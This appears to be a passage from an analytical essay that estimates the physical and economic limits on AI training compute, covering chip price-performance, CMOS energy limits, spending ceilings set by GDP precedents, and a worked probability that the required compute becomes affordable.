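Part of the 40% comes from changes that cannot happen again. Nvidia added circuits for 16-bit numbers in 2016 and circuits for multiplying matrices in 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that these two changes raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. Spread over 18 years, a tenfold gain equals 14% a year. Without it, speed per dollar in the Nvidia series would have grown about 21% a year instead of 37%.

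Using shorter numbers is another such gain. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, and Nvidia has gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and now 4. Going from 16 to 4 bits could make training about four times cheaper if the resulting models are as good, but there would be little left to cut after that. Counting bit-operations (operations multiplied by bits per number), as Epoch AI does, removes only part of this effect. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip is 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, instead of the usual two times, so its bit-operation score is 56% higher when measured at 4 bits. That extra speed doesn't help a training run that uses 16-bit numbers.

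Competition could also reduce Nvidia's profit margin. Nesov calculates that even if 90% of the price of an H100 server were margin, removing it would lower the all-in cost by only about 62%, because networking and buildings would cost the same. Price-performance would rise by a factor of 2.6, equal to nearly three years of progress at 40% a year.

If chips stop improving, owners will have less reason to replace them. Using chips for ten years instead of four would make computation 2.5 times cheaper, provided they last that long. The graphics chips in the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019, failed after 2.8 years on average, though replacements installed in 2017 were more reliable.

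Together, 4-bit training, zero margins and ten-year lifetimes would multiply price-performance by 26, from the four-year baseline of 2.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar to about 6 × 10¹⁹. This gain equals ten years of progress at the recent rate and requires no improvement in transistors.

### Heat, leakage and the size of a transistor

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and a chip that can't get rid of it has to run slower. The energy needed to switch a transistor is roughly proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) times the square of the voltage. For decades engineers lowered the voltage as they shrank transistors, so chips could do more work without running hotter. That largely ended in the mid-2000s, and chips now run at about 0.7 volts.

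Leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it should be off, limits how far the voltage can be lowered. At room temperature, even an ideal transistor of the usual kind needs a change of 60 millivolts to reduce the current tenfold, so a transistor running at very low voltage never turns off properly. The theoretical minimum is 36 millivolts, but Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, consider anything under about 100 millivolts (0.1 volts) unrealistic in a practical device. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would reduce the switching energy by a factor of 49.

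Engineers have overcome a leakage problem before. In the early 2000s, industry projections showed leakage overtaking all other uses of power in processors within the decade. At the leakage rates of older, flat transistors, a chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors would waste about 520 watts, compared with the 700 watts the whole H100 is designed to use. Manufacturers then adopted transistors shaped like raised fins, which would waste only about a hundredth of a watt in the same calculation.

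Lithography, the use of light to print circuits on silicon, also limits chips. One exposure can cover only a limited area, and the largest chips, such as the 814-square-millimetre H100, nearly fill it. The printed features are also getting harder to shrink. In the chip industry's 2022 roadmap, the spacing between transistor gates falls only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. Even if everything on the chip shrank by the same proportion, density would rise by just 60%. Further shrinking is physically possible, since estimates of the smallest workable gate range from 0.5 to 3 nanometres.

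Thermodynamics also sets a minimum on the energy that ordinary circuits use, because they constantly erase bits. For example, a circuit that adds two numbers keeps the sum and discards the numbers. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

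Thermal noise would cause constant errors in a circuit running at Landauer's bound. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical minimum for reliable logic at about 100 kT, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, per switch. Its simulations suggest that today's best transistors use 3 to 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, about a hundred times as much.

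### The most efficient chip that present technology allows

A multiplication takes many switches and a lot of wire, so the floor for one transistor doesn't say how efficient a whole chip could be. Ho and colleagues estimate this for CMOS, the technology in nearly all present processors. They add up two kinds of energy:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

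They leave out leakage because it would be negligible in a chip that came near the limit.

The estimate of the number of switches starts with a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. This circuit needs about 300 transistors, and typically a tenth of a chip's transistors switch at any moment, which gives 30 switches. Real chips also need control circuits, and in the H100 these and other overheads seem to multiply the number of transistors by about ten. The high estimate of 3,000 switches includes that overhead and assumes that every transistor switches. Each switch also charges one wire.

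| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Earlier estimates of the minimum for reliable switching |
| Switches, and wires, per operation | 30 to 3,000 | The 4-bit multiplier, without and with overheads |
| Wire capacitance | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre | A tenth of today's value, up to today's value |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Five times the smallest plausible transistor width, up to five times the roadmap's 2037 gate spacing |
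| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | The lowest practical voltage, up to the roadmap's projection |

At the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, transistors use 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and wires use 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the chip could perform about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues instead draw random values from the ranges. Their central estimate is lower, at 4.7 × 10¹⁵, because in most draws either the transistors or the wires use much more energy than the middle value, and that larger amount makes up most of the total. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction.

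The estimate is for 4-bit arithmetic. The number of circuits in a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation should take 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. That lowers the maximum to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². If 16-bit efficiency kept growing by 55% a year, as in Del Sozzo and colleagues' series, chips would reach this maximum about 12 years after the H100's release in 2022. An earlier study of graphics chips found that 32-bit efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, and at that pace it would take 21 years. If the maximum were wrong by a factor of five, these dates would shift by four to six years.

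The central estimate looks somewhat optimistic, because about three quarters of the range for energy per switch lies below the minimum that Mamaluy and colleagues give for reliable logic. Using that minimum would lower the result at the middle values from 9 × 10¹⁵ to 6 × 10¹⁵. However, neural networks tolerate some errors, so they might not need such reliable logic.

The wires are a bigger worry. Their capacitance per metre has stayed about the same since 2007, yet the middle value is based on a threefold fall. Ho and colleagues also count only wires about as long as those inside the arithmetic unit. Fetching one bit from memory now takes about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), more than thirty times the energy of a 16-bit operation, so a chip could approach their maximum only if it fetched data from memory very rarely.

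### From joules to dollars

A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour a dollar buys 7.2 × 10⁷ joules. At 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, that pays for 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. A dollar couldn't buy more than this even if the chips were free. Cotra assumed a maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, nearly three times as much.

Her figure is still possible. It would require either electricity at 1.8 cents per kilowatt-hour or chips that perform 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per joule. Under Ho and colleagues' distribution, the chance of such chips is about one in four. The figure also requires hardware that costs almost nothing and 4-bit arithmetic, because the electricity limit for 16-bit numbers is only about 2 × 10²² FLOP per dollar.

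Hardware is a long way from costing almost nothing. The baseline chip costs $50 for every watt it draws, while supplying that watt for four years costs less than $2. Buildings, cooling and power supply alone cost about $5,000 per H100 in Nesov's figures, four times what the chip's electricity would cost over four years. They last longer than chips, but even spread over twenty years, their cost would add more than 80% to the electricity bill. The price per watt of Nvidia's fastest chips has also risen about 13% a year.

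If chips reached the CMOS limit for 16-bit arithmetic and still cost $50 per watt, a dollar would buy about 130 times as much computation as it does now. The table compares this with the other cases.

| Case | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|
| Baseline, whole purchase charged to one 3.5-month run | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Baseline, cost spread over four years | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| CMOS limit, 16-bit, hardware at $50 per watt | 3 × 10²⁰ |
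| CMOS limit, 4-bit, hardware at $50 per watt | 5 × 10²¹ |
| CMOS limit, 16-bit, electricity only | 2 × 10²² |
| CMOS limit, 4-bit, electricity only | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| Cotra's assumed maximum | 10²⁴ |

The four CMOS cases span three orders of magnitude in FLOP per dollar. Precision accounts for a factor of 16, and whether hardware is treated as free accounts for a factor of about 70. Thinner margins and ten-year lifetimes could raise FLOP per dollar about sixfold in each of the two cases where hardware costs $50 per watt. Hardware seems unlikely ever to become so cheap that electricity is the main cost, so a long-run price near 10²¹ or 10²² FLOP per dollar is easier to defend than one near 10²⁴. At that price, any given level of spending would buy 100 to 1,000 times less compute than at Cotra's maximum.

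### The limit on all the world's computing

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, has separate limits on how much computing a dollar can buy and how much computing the world can do.

To estimate the limit per dollar, *GATE* uses the same 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule but assumes that electricity falls from 10 cents to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. This gives about 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar. The result matches Cotra's 10²⁴ only because of the low electricity price, since the same method at 5 cents gives the 3.6 × 10²³ in the table. Spread over ten years, 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar is 10²³ FLOP a year for each dollar of hardware, compared with 10¹⁸ today. *GATE* allows for an error of a factor of 100 in either direction, partly because some other bottleneck might stop progress first.

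Waste heat limits how much computing the world can do. *GATE* estimates from the Earth's temperature that the planet radiates roughly 5 × 10²⁴ joules a year. It limits computing to 1% of that, or 5 × 10²² joules, on the grounds that much more waste heat would damage the environment. Multiplying this energy by the CMOS efficiency gives a cap of about 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year.

The inputs are uncertain enough that *GATE* lets users set the cap anywhere from about 9 × 10³⁴ to 5 × 10⁴¹. At the low end, computing uses as much energy as the whole world does today, on chips two standard deviations worse than the central estimate. At the high end, it uses all the energy the Earth radiates, on chips two standard deviations better.

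The central cap matters little for one training run, because a buyer would run out of money long before reaching it. Using 5 × 10²² joules in a year would cost about $700 trillion at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than six times the world's yearly output. A buyer who spent 1% of the American economy, about $300 billion, on electricity alone would get 10³⁵ FLOP at the CMOS limit, less than a thousandth of the cap. That would take about a fifth of the electricity the world now generates, so the price would be unlikely to stay at 5 cents. The cap does rule out the evolution anchor with 2020 algorithms, which requires 10⁴¹ FLOP and would take 500 years at the cap of 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year.

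### Ways past the limit

The CMOS estimate covers only digital chips that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and discard the energy of each switch. It also excludes optical connections and carbon nanotube wires. Other designs could do better, and progress could continue even if some of them failed.

Stacking layers of transistors is the option closest to current practice. It fits more transistors into the same space and shortens the wires between them, which saves energy. But heat escapes less easily from the inner layers, so many of their transistors would have to stay off much of the time. The factory also has to make every layer, so stacking doesn't automatically lower the cost per transistor.

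Mamaluy and colleagues favour chips designed only to multiply matrices, which is most of the computation in large language models. A digital circuit needs thousands of switches to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. An analog circuit can represent the numbers as amounts of charge and do the same with a few charge transfers. Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that such hardware could use 1 to 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per operation, compared with 10 to 100 picojoules for whole systems today, an improvement of 100 to 10,000 times.

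Their figure for today's systems looks high. The H100's specifications imply 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation at full speed, and less than 2 at 40% utilisation. The target is also less radical than it sounds, because Ho and colleagues' maximum efficiency for ordinary digital chips works out at 3.4 femtojoules per 16-bit operation and 0.2 per 4-bit operation. So analog chips may make that maximum easier to approach, but not take efficiency far beyond it. The evidence so far comes from simulations, and the analog designs need transistors that manufacturers have not yet optimised for the purpose.

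Reversible computing could in principle cut energy use further. Landauer's bound applies to erasing information, and a reversible circuit keeps enough information to run backwards, so it can recover most of the energy from each step. But it needs more operations and more space. Because hardware makes up about 97% of the baseline cost, saving electricity by using more hardware would make computation more expensive. Reversible chips would save money only once ordinary hardware had become so cheap that electricity made up most of the cost.

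### Why progress could end sooner

Chips could also stop improving long before they reach any physical limit, because the research depends on money from chip sales. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2024, Nvidia had $61 billion in revenue, spent $9 billion on research and made an operating profit of $33 billion. AMD, its closest rival, spent $6 billion of its $23 billion in revenue on research and made almost no profit. If competition brought Nvidia's profit margin closer to AMD's, buyers would get a one-time discount, but Nvidia would have less profit to put into the next generation of chips.

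*GATE* has a formula for how research spending affects progress. Leaving aside the final slowdown near the physical limit, the yearly growth rate of price-performance is proportional to

(research spending)^0.14 ÷ (price-performance)^0.077

Each tenfold improvement therefore makes the next one harder, and research spending has to rise about 3.5 times to keep the same pace. If spending stays flat, a growth rate of 27.5% a year, *GATE*'s starting value, would fall only to 23% after a tenfold improvement. Under this formula, a plateau in chip sales would slow progress but come nowhere near ending it.

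The evidence for the formula is weak, however. The exponent of 0.14 comes mostly from a study of the chess program Stockfish, and *GATE* lets users choose any value up to 1. Halving research spending slows progress by only 9% if the exponent is 0.14, but by 50% if it is 1. The formula also assumes that a company can buy any amount of research. But a new generation of chips needs new factories and machines, which companies will build only if they expect to sell enough chips to recover the cost. If sales stopped growing, one generation might fail to pay for itself, and nobody would finance the next.

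AI spending might instead speed up progress for a few years. One commenter on Nesov's post expects unusually fast gains until 2030, as recent research spending produces results and Nvidia's margins shrink. Makers of phones and other electronics will also keep paying for better transistors whatever happens to AI budgets, although AI now accounts for much of the growth in demand.

In *GATE*, progress also slows as chips approach their maximum, with the rate proportional to the remaining distance on a logarithmic scale. If nothing else changed, the first half of its five orders of magnitude of improvement would take 29 years, instead of 21 at a constant rate.

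If chip research depends on growing sales, S and P are linked. Once spending on AI reached its ceiling, chip revenue would level off and price-performance might stall soon afterwards. A forecast in which chips improve for decades after spending peaks would then overstate how much compute is affordable. If price-performance grows 40% a year, losing ten years of progress would reduce affordable compute by a factor of 29.

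## How much anyone would spend on one training run

Forecasters cannot directly measure the most that a company or government would pay for a training run, because nobody has come close to spending that much. At the four-year price of 2.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, a run as large as Grok 4's would cost about $220 million, which is less than 0.001% of US GDP.

Forecasters have mostly set a ceiling on spending by looking at what countries have paid for other huge projects. Another way is to estimate how much a developer could earn from transformative AI and how much of that money it could raise in advance.

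### The 1% rule

Cotra set the ceiling on spending for one training run at 1% of the richest country's GDP, based on past megaprojects, mainly the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. In her projection, spending on the largest run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years until about 2040. Growth then slows as spending nears the ceiling.

One objection to using US GDP is that the developer might be a multinational company whose fortunes depend on the world economy. World output is nearly four times US GDP, so 1% of it would allow a run nearly four times as expensive. Cotra had considered using world output, but she would have paired it with a lower percentage because she thought organisations coordinate less well across the world than within one country. She kept national GDP because it offers more precedents.

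Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) used the same threshold, 1% of GDP, which was $233 billion for the United States in 2021. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, thought 1% was very high and tried 0.1% instead. Neither based the limit on what a developer would gain.

Cotra sketched a way to forecast spending on a training run from how much a transformative model would be worth to the world, how much of that value its developer could keep, and how large the developer would be by then. Suppose a run has a 10% chance of producing a model that would earn its owner $10 trillion in today's money. A company that cared only about expected profit would pay up to $1 trillion for the run. Cotra expected real companies to spend less than such a calculation justifies, because they might be unable to raise the money.

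### What past projects cost

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took 0.4% of US GDP in their most expensive years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). Other sources give higher figures, partly because they count different things. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) uses 0.8% for the Apollo era, but that covers all of NASA. An investor's blog post, *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, gives shares of GDP for several infrastructure booms, and the St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020) gives one for the Second World War.

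| Project | Share of US GDP in the peak year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | Congressional Research Service |
| Apollo | 0.4% | Congressional Research Service |
| All of NASA during Apollo | 0.8% | Berg and Ho |
| Telecom boom, 2000 | 1.2% | *Just how much are we spending on AI?* |
| Interstate highways, 1964 | 2.0% | *Just how much are we spending on AI?* |
| Railways, 1870 | 6.0% | *Just how much are we spending on AI?* |
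| National defence, 1943 and 1944 | more than 40% | St. Louis Fed |

The 1% figure is two and a half times the share in the first two rows, but those are shares for a single year, and a developer could pay for a training run over several years. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, about 1% of 1945 GDP. (The blog post gives 0.9%, probably because it divides the total cost by one year's output.) Casey Dreier, who compiled the costs of the American Moon programme for the Planetary Society, put the total at $28 billion. The same share of GDP in 2020 would be $717 billion, or 3.4%.

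Cotra's 1% is about the total cost of the Manhattan Project, or a third of the total cost of the Moon programme. But those totals include research, factories and failed attempts, while the 1% covers only the final training run.

The infrastructure booms took a larger share of the economy, but they are better precedents for what the whole AI industry might spend than for spending on a single project. Many railway companies built many lines, and each line could earn money without the others.

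Both government projects also had a rival to beat and a clear goal. The Congressional Research Service contrasts them with American research on energy technology after the oil shocks of the 1970s, which had several conflicting goals and never took more than 0.1% of GDP. A government that wanted AI for many purposes but had no deadline might also spend no more than about 0.1% of GDP.

### From industry spending to the cost of one run

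News reports about AI spending usually give the capital spending of one company or of the whole industry, which is far more than the cost of a training run. After first-quarter earnings in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion that year, up 77% from 2025, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. The total is now higher, because Amazon has since raised its plan to about $220 billion, as Fortune reported in July, and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion, as SiliconANGLE reported the same month.

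$725 billion is 2.3% of US GDP, which is about $31 trillion. Not all of it pays for AI, and some of it is spent abroad. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, used market research to estimate that AI servers made up from a third (Amazon) to 55% (Microsoft) of each company's capital spending in 2024. He expected the share to rise.

Suppose Amazon spends part of its $220 billion on a cluster of 500,000 Blackwell chips, which would be among the largest in the world. At the $55,000 per chip used earlier, the cluster costs $27.5 billion. A training run that uses all of it for 3.5 months takes up 7.3% of the cluster's four-year life, so the run's share of the cost is $2 billion.

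| Sum | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of four companies in 2026 | $725 billion | 2.3% |
| Amazon's capital spending in 2026 | $220 billion | 0.7% |
| One cluster of 500,000 chips | $27.5 billion | 0.09% |
| One run's share of the cluster | $2 billion | 0.006% |

The run in the last row would have to cost 150 times as much to reach 1% of GDP, so it would be wrong to conclude from the first row that the industry had already passed Cotra's ceiling. The run in the last row would still be very large by current standards, using 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nine times as much as Grok 4's.

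The last step depends on how long the chips stay in use. Epoch AI used the same method but assumed developers replace their hardware after two years, which would double the run's share to $4 billion.

The relation between these sums can be written as a formula. If K is the yearly cost of all the computing hardware a developer uses (its purchase price divided by its working life in years), f the fraction of that hardware working on the run, and d the length of the run in years, then

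S = K × f × d

A training run costs $300 billion when K × f × d equals that amount. If the run takes 3.5 months and uses all the developer's hardware, K must be about $1 trillion a year, and the hardware must have cost $4.1 trillion to buy. If the run takes a full year, K falls to $300 billion a year and the purchase price to $1.2 trillion. A developer could therefore reach a ceiling of 1% of GDP more easily with a longer run, but even a year-long run would need hardware worth more than a year and a half of the four companies' present capital spending.

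In practice f is well below one, because developers also use their chips to run experiments, generate training data and serve customers. Dean, whose forecast accompanied AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, expected the leading company to use about 20% of its computing for training runs in 2027. He expected that company to have up to 20% of the world's AI computing, and the world to spend $1 trillion on AI data centres that year. Multiplying these three figures gives roughly $40 billion for all of the leading company's training runs in a year, about an eighth of Cotra's ceiling.

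### What OpenAI plans to spend

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on data centres over eight years. In February 2026 Reuters, citing a single unnamed source, reported a much lower figure of about $600 billion on computing through 2030. *Just how much are we spending on AI?* lists planned spending of $295 billion for 2030 alone, which would fit the Reuters figure only if about half of the $600 billion were spent that year.

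If OpenAI spent $295 billion on computing in one year, that would be close to 1% of US GDP, but it would cover all of the company's computing. At Dean's 20%, training runs would get about $59 billion, and a run that took half of that would cost about $30 billion, or 0.1% of GDP. OpenAI's reported plans are therefore closer to Alexander's ceiling than to Cotra's.

The plans may also change with revenue. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in September 2026. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both companies' revenues would have to grow several times over to pay for $295 billion of computing a year.

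### How revenue and outside money move the ceiling

If a company spends half its annual revenue on computing and a quarter of that on its largest training run, the run costs an eighth of its annual revenue. A company with $70 billion in revenue could then pay for a run of about $9 billion without borrowing. A $300 billion run would take revenue of $2.4 trillion, or about 8% of US GDP. AI would have to do a large part of the economy's work before customers paid one developer that much.

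The most anyone would spend on one training run depends on how useful AI already is. If each new model earns enough to pay for a larger one, spending can climb towards 1% of GDP without anyone betting on a distant result. If AI is worth little until it becomes transformative, developers will have to persuade someone to fund the last few steps in advance. A high compute requirement and a low spending ceiling may therefore go together, which a forecaster who treats them as independent could miss.

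Investors can fund training runs before the revenue arrives, but they may lose patience. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the current cost of developing a leading model at several billion dollars, which covers more than the final training run. It finds that only five companies have been able to spend that much, and that three of them (Google, Meta and xAI) have little to show for it. That seems harsh on Google, whose models have stayed close to the best. But if most developers earned poor returns, investors would have less reason to finance runs a hundred times as expensive.

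AI chips also make poor collateral for lenders. *GATE* assumes that computing hardware loses about 30% of its value a year. At that rate, a lender that seized the chips after three years would recover about a third of what they cost, whereas it would recover most of the value of a building or a power line. Loans for chips therefore need to be short, and borrowers need revenue soon.

Governments do not have to make a profit. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches human abilities. According to *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, an essay critical of the recommendation, the programme could commit the government to hundreds of billions of dollars over a few years, and the commission gave almost no argument for it.

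Berg and Ho calculated that such a programme would cost $122 billion a year if it matched the Manhattan Project's 0.4% of GDP, and $244 billion if it matched NASA's 0.8%. By their estimate, three years at the higher rate would pay for a 100-day run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than 5,000 times as much as GPT-4's training run. The programme would spend $732 billion, well over Cotra's ceiling, but the run would use only about 7% of the hardware's four-year life, worth $50 billion. Under the accounting rule given earlier, the run would exceed the ceiling only if the government had no other use for the chips.

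A government could also pool chips that companies already own. Berg and Ho estimate that this alone would give the largest American project four to five times as much computing power. Pooling would not require more spending, so an estimate of the most anyone would spend does not account for this gain.

Berg and Ho were not predicting that any of this would happen. A war over Taiwan might prompt such a project, but it would also cut off the supply of chips. Governments can also lower the spending ceiling by limiting the size of training runs or refusing permits for data centres and power plants.

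### Letting a model choose the investment

*GATE* calculates how much investment would be worthwhile, rather than fixing a ceiling in advance. In its model, a planner divides each year's economic output among consumption, computing hardware, research on chips and algorithms, and other capital. The planner chooses the divisions that give people the most value from consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less.

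Investment in computing makes larger training runs possible, which automate more tasks. Automation raises output, which leaves more to invest. The planner also has to divide computing between training better models and running existing ones. Spending on a run therefore rises when the benefits of further automation exceed what people give up for it.

The result depends heavily on how gradually AI becomes useful. *GATE* has one setting for the compute needed to automate every task and another for the "FLOP gap", the number of orders of magnitude between that level and the level where automation begins to spread. Suppose full automation takes 10³² effective FLOP. With a gap of five, automation starts to spread at 10²⁷ FLOP, and each tenfold increase automates another fifth of the tasks that were unautomated at the start. A 10²⁹ FLOP model would automate 40% of them. With a gap of two, automation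 would start only at 10³⁰ FLOP, so the 10²⁹ FLOP model would add nothing to output.

Spending in this model therefore depends on what AI can do, which a fixed 1% leaves out. But the planner differs from a company or a government in important ways. It never competes with rivals or has to convince a lender, and in the basic version of the model it knows in advance how much compute automation will take. *GATE* has optional settings for uncertainty, which should reduce investment according to the paper, and for the tendency to underinvest in research that also benefits others. The investment it calculates is therefore better evidence of what would be worth spending than of what anyone would spend.

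### Why twice the money may not buy twice the compute

Multiplying S by P assumes that the price of computing stays the same however much people buy. That is reasonable for a small customer, but a buyer spending 1% of GDP would have to compete for chips with everyone else.

The computing power available to leading AI companies has recently tripled each year. Roughly, better chips account for a factor of 1.4, new factories for 1.2, and AI taking over production capacity from phones and other devices for 1.8. The last factor will soon run out, since AI's share of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre process, one of the most advanced in use, is on course to rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027. Without it, growth would fall to about 1.7 times a year. If chips also stopped improving, growth would fall to about 1.2 times a year, all of it from new factories.

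New chip factories open slowly because they need lithography machines that only one company makes, and the supply of those machines will probably limit expansion until at least 2030. In 2025, Dean similarly expected memory and advanced packaging to limit growth in chip production to 1.65 times a year through 2027. After that, he expected a shortage of wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips, to slow growth to about 1.25 times a year.

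Revenue has been growing much faster than this, with Anthropic's rising about tenfold a year. If a company's revenue rises tenfold while its computing only triples, each unit of computing has to bring in more than three times as much. The company could use a smaller share of its computing for training, but then it would risk falling behind. It could also raise its profit margin, but a margin that starts at 80% would have to reach 94% after one such year, which competitors would probably prevent. Otherwise, the owners of chips could raise their prices and take much of the extra revenue.

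The price of renting chips has no obvious limit until computing costs as much as the labour it replaces. If a single H100 could do the work of a software engineer, that work could be worth more than $250,000 a year at present wages, about 15 times the chip's current rent. If rents rose that far, $300 billion would rent only a fifteenth as much compute as it does now.

Prices have already started to rise. By mid-2026, short-term rental prices for AI chips were at least 40% above their low in February. Google reportedly pays SpaceX, which now owns xAI, $900 million a month for 110,000 Blackwell chips, or about $11 per chip-hour. Spreading a $55,000 purchase price over four years gives $1.57 per hour. A 3.5-month run on those chips would therefore cost $3.2 billion at the reported rent and $440 million at the purchase price. Part of the difference pays for electricity, staff and interest, but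 much of it probably reflects scarcity. (A company that owns its chips does not escape this entirely, because it gives up the rent that it could have charged.)

Prices may not rise fifteenfold. Millions of automated software engineers would probably lower the value of each one's work, and tasks in the physical world, such as testing a drug on patients, would still take time however cheap the engineering became. Free models that anyone can run limit what the leading companies can charge. High prices also encourage chipmakers to build more factories, though these take years to complete.

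*GATE* accounts for this with a cost that depends on how fast the world adds computing. If g is the amount of new computing divided by the amount that already exists, the cost relative to its normal level is

((1 + a × g)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × g)

where a sets the strength of the effect and χ (chi) how steeply it rises. *GATE* uses values of χ above 2. With χ at 2.5 and a at 1, adding as much computing as already exists costs 1.9 times the normal price, and adding twice as much costs 2.9 times the normal price. Doubling the amount of new computing thus takes about three times as much money.

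Under this formula, a buyer who expanded slowly would pay close to the normal price. Shortages therefore seem to affect when a run becomes affordable more than whether it ever does. If the spending ceiling applies only several decades from now, chipmakers will have had time to build factories. But a government that wanted to reach the ceiling in three years could lose much of its money to higher prices, an effect that Berg and Ho's calculation leaves out.

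Electricity supply is also slow to expand. Berg and Ho estimated that their largest project, which would use all the main AI chips in the United States, would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Gas plants to power it might cost about $8 billion, a small part of the budget, but power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. A $300 billion run lasting 3.5 months would take 75 million of today's Blackwell chips, which would draw about 80 gigawatts before cooling. That is 6% of the generating capacity that Dean projected for the United States in 2027.

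### Low, middle and high ceilings

The table gives three ceilings on spending, in today's dollars. Each covers only one run's share of the hardware cost, and the compute figures in the fourth column are calculated as if prices do not rise with demand.

| Ceiling | Cost of one run | Share of US GDP | Compute at today's price | Hardware needed for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $30 billion | 0.1% | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | $120 billion |
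| Middle | $300 billion | 1% | 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP | $1.2 trillion |
| High | $3 trillion | 10% | 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP | $12 trillion |

The low ceiling assumes that private companies keep paying for AI out of revenue and investment, and that each uses most of its computing for customers and experiments. It requires no government project or great change in the economy. A company with about $240 billion in yearly revenue could reach this ceiling if it divided its spending as in the earlier example.

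The middle ceiling of $300 billion assumes that one developer can control computing power on the scale of today's whole industry and use nearly all of it for a single run. The developer could reach that scale through enormous revenue, a merger of several companies' efforts, or a government project that outspent NASA at its peak. The ceiling seems generous but defensible as a long-run limit. It is more than anyone has announced, but the American economy has supported larger investment booms, and the four companies already spend more than twice as much each year on everything they build.

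Spending would reach the high ceiling of 10% of the economy only if a country mobilised as if for war, or if AI were already speeding up economic growth. Defence took four times that share of the American economy in 1943 and 1944, so 10% is possible, but a government would need to believe that its survival depended on the result. Relying on growth makes the ceiling partly circular, because an AI that had enlarged the economy enough to pay for a $3 trillion run might already be close to transformative, and the run would then matter much less.

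## Calculating the probability that the required compute is affordable

A forecaster can calculate the feasibility probability, the chance that R will ever be affordable, in five steps.

1. Choose the year whose algorithms the estimate assumes.
2. Choose a probability distribution for R with those algorithms. Remove the values that past training runs have ruled out, and rescale the rest to sum to one.
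3. Multiply the spending ceiling by the price-performance at the end of chip scaling. The product is A, the affordable compute.
4. Add up the probability of every value of R that is no larger than A.
5. Repeat the calculation with other plausible ceilings and prices, and average the answers, giving more weight to the more plausible ones.

If L is the largest run that has failed to produce transformative AI (TAI), steps 2 to 4 amount to

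feasibility probability = (Pr(R ≤ A) − Pr(R ≤ L)) ÷ (1 − Pr(R ≤ L))

where the probabilities on the right are those from before the removal.

### An illustrative case

Suppose that, with today's algorithms, log₁₀ R is normally distributed with a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 3. The median requirement is then 10³² FLOP, and R has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 10²⁹ and 10³⁵ FLOP. These numbers are only illustrative, though the median is within the range of published estimates. L is the compute used to train Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the spending ceiling is $300 billion, about 1% of US GDP.

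If chips stopped improving now, a dollar would continue to buy 2.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so A would be 7 × 10²⁹. The logarithm of A would be 29.85, which is 0.72 standard deviations below the mean. A normal distribution has 23.63% of its probability below that point and 3.86% below L. The feasibility probability is therefore (23.63 − 3.86) ÷ (100 − 3.86), or about 21%.

The table repeats the calculation for three later prices and for the low and high spending ceilings.

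| Final price-performance (FLOP per dollar) | $30 billion ceiling | $300 billion ceiling | $3 trillion ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 × 10¹⁸ (chips stop now) | 11% | 21% | 32% |
| 2.3 × 10²⁰ (a hundredfold gain) | 32% | 46% | 60% |
| 10²² | 55% | 68% | 79% |
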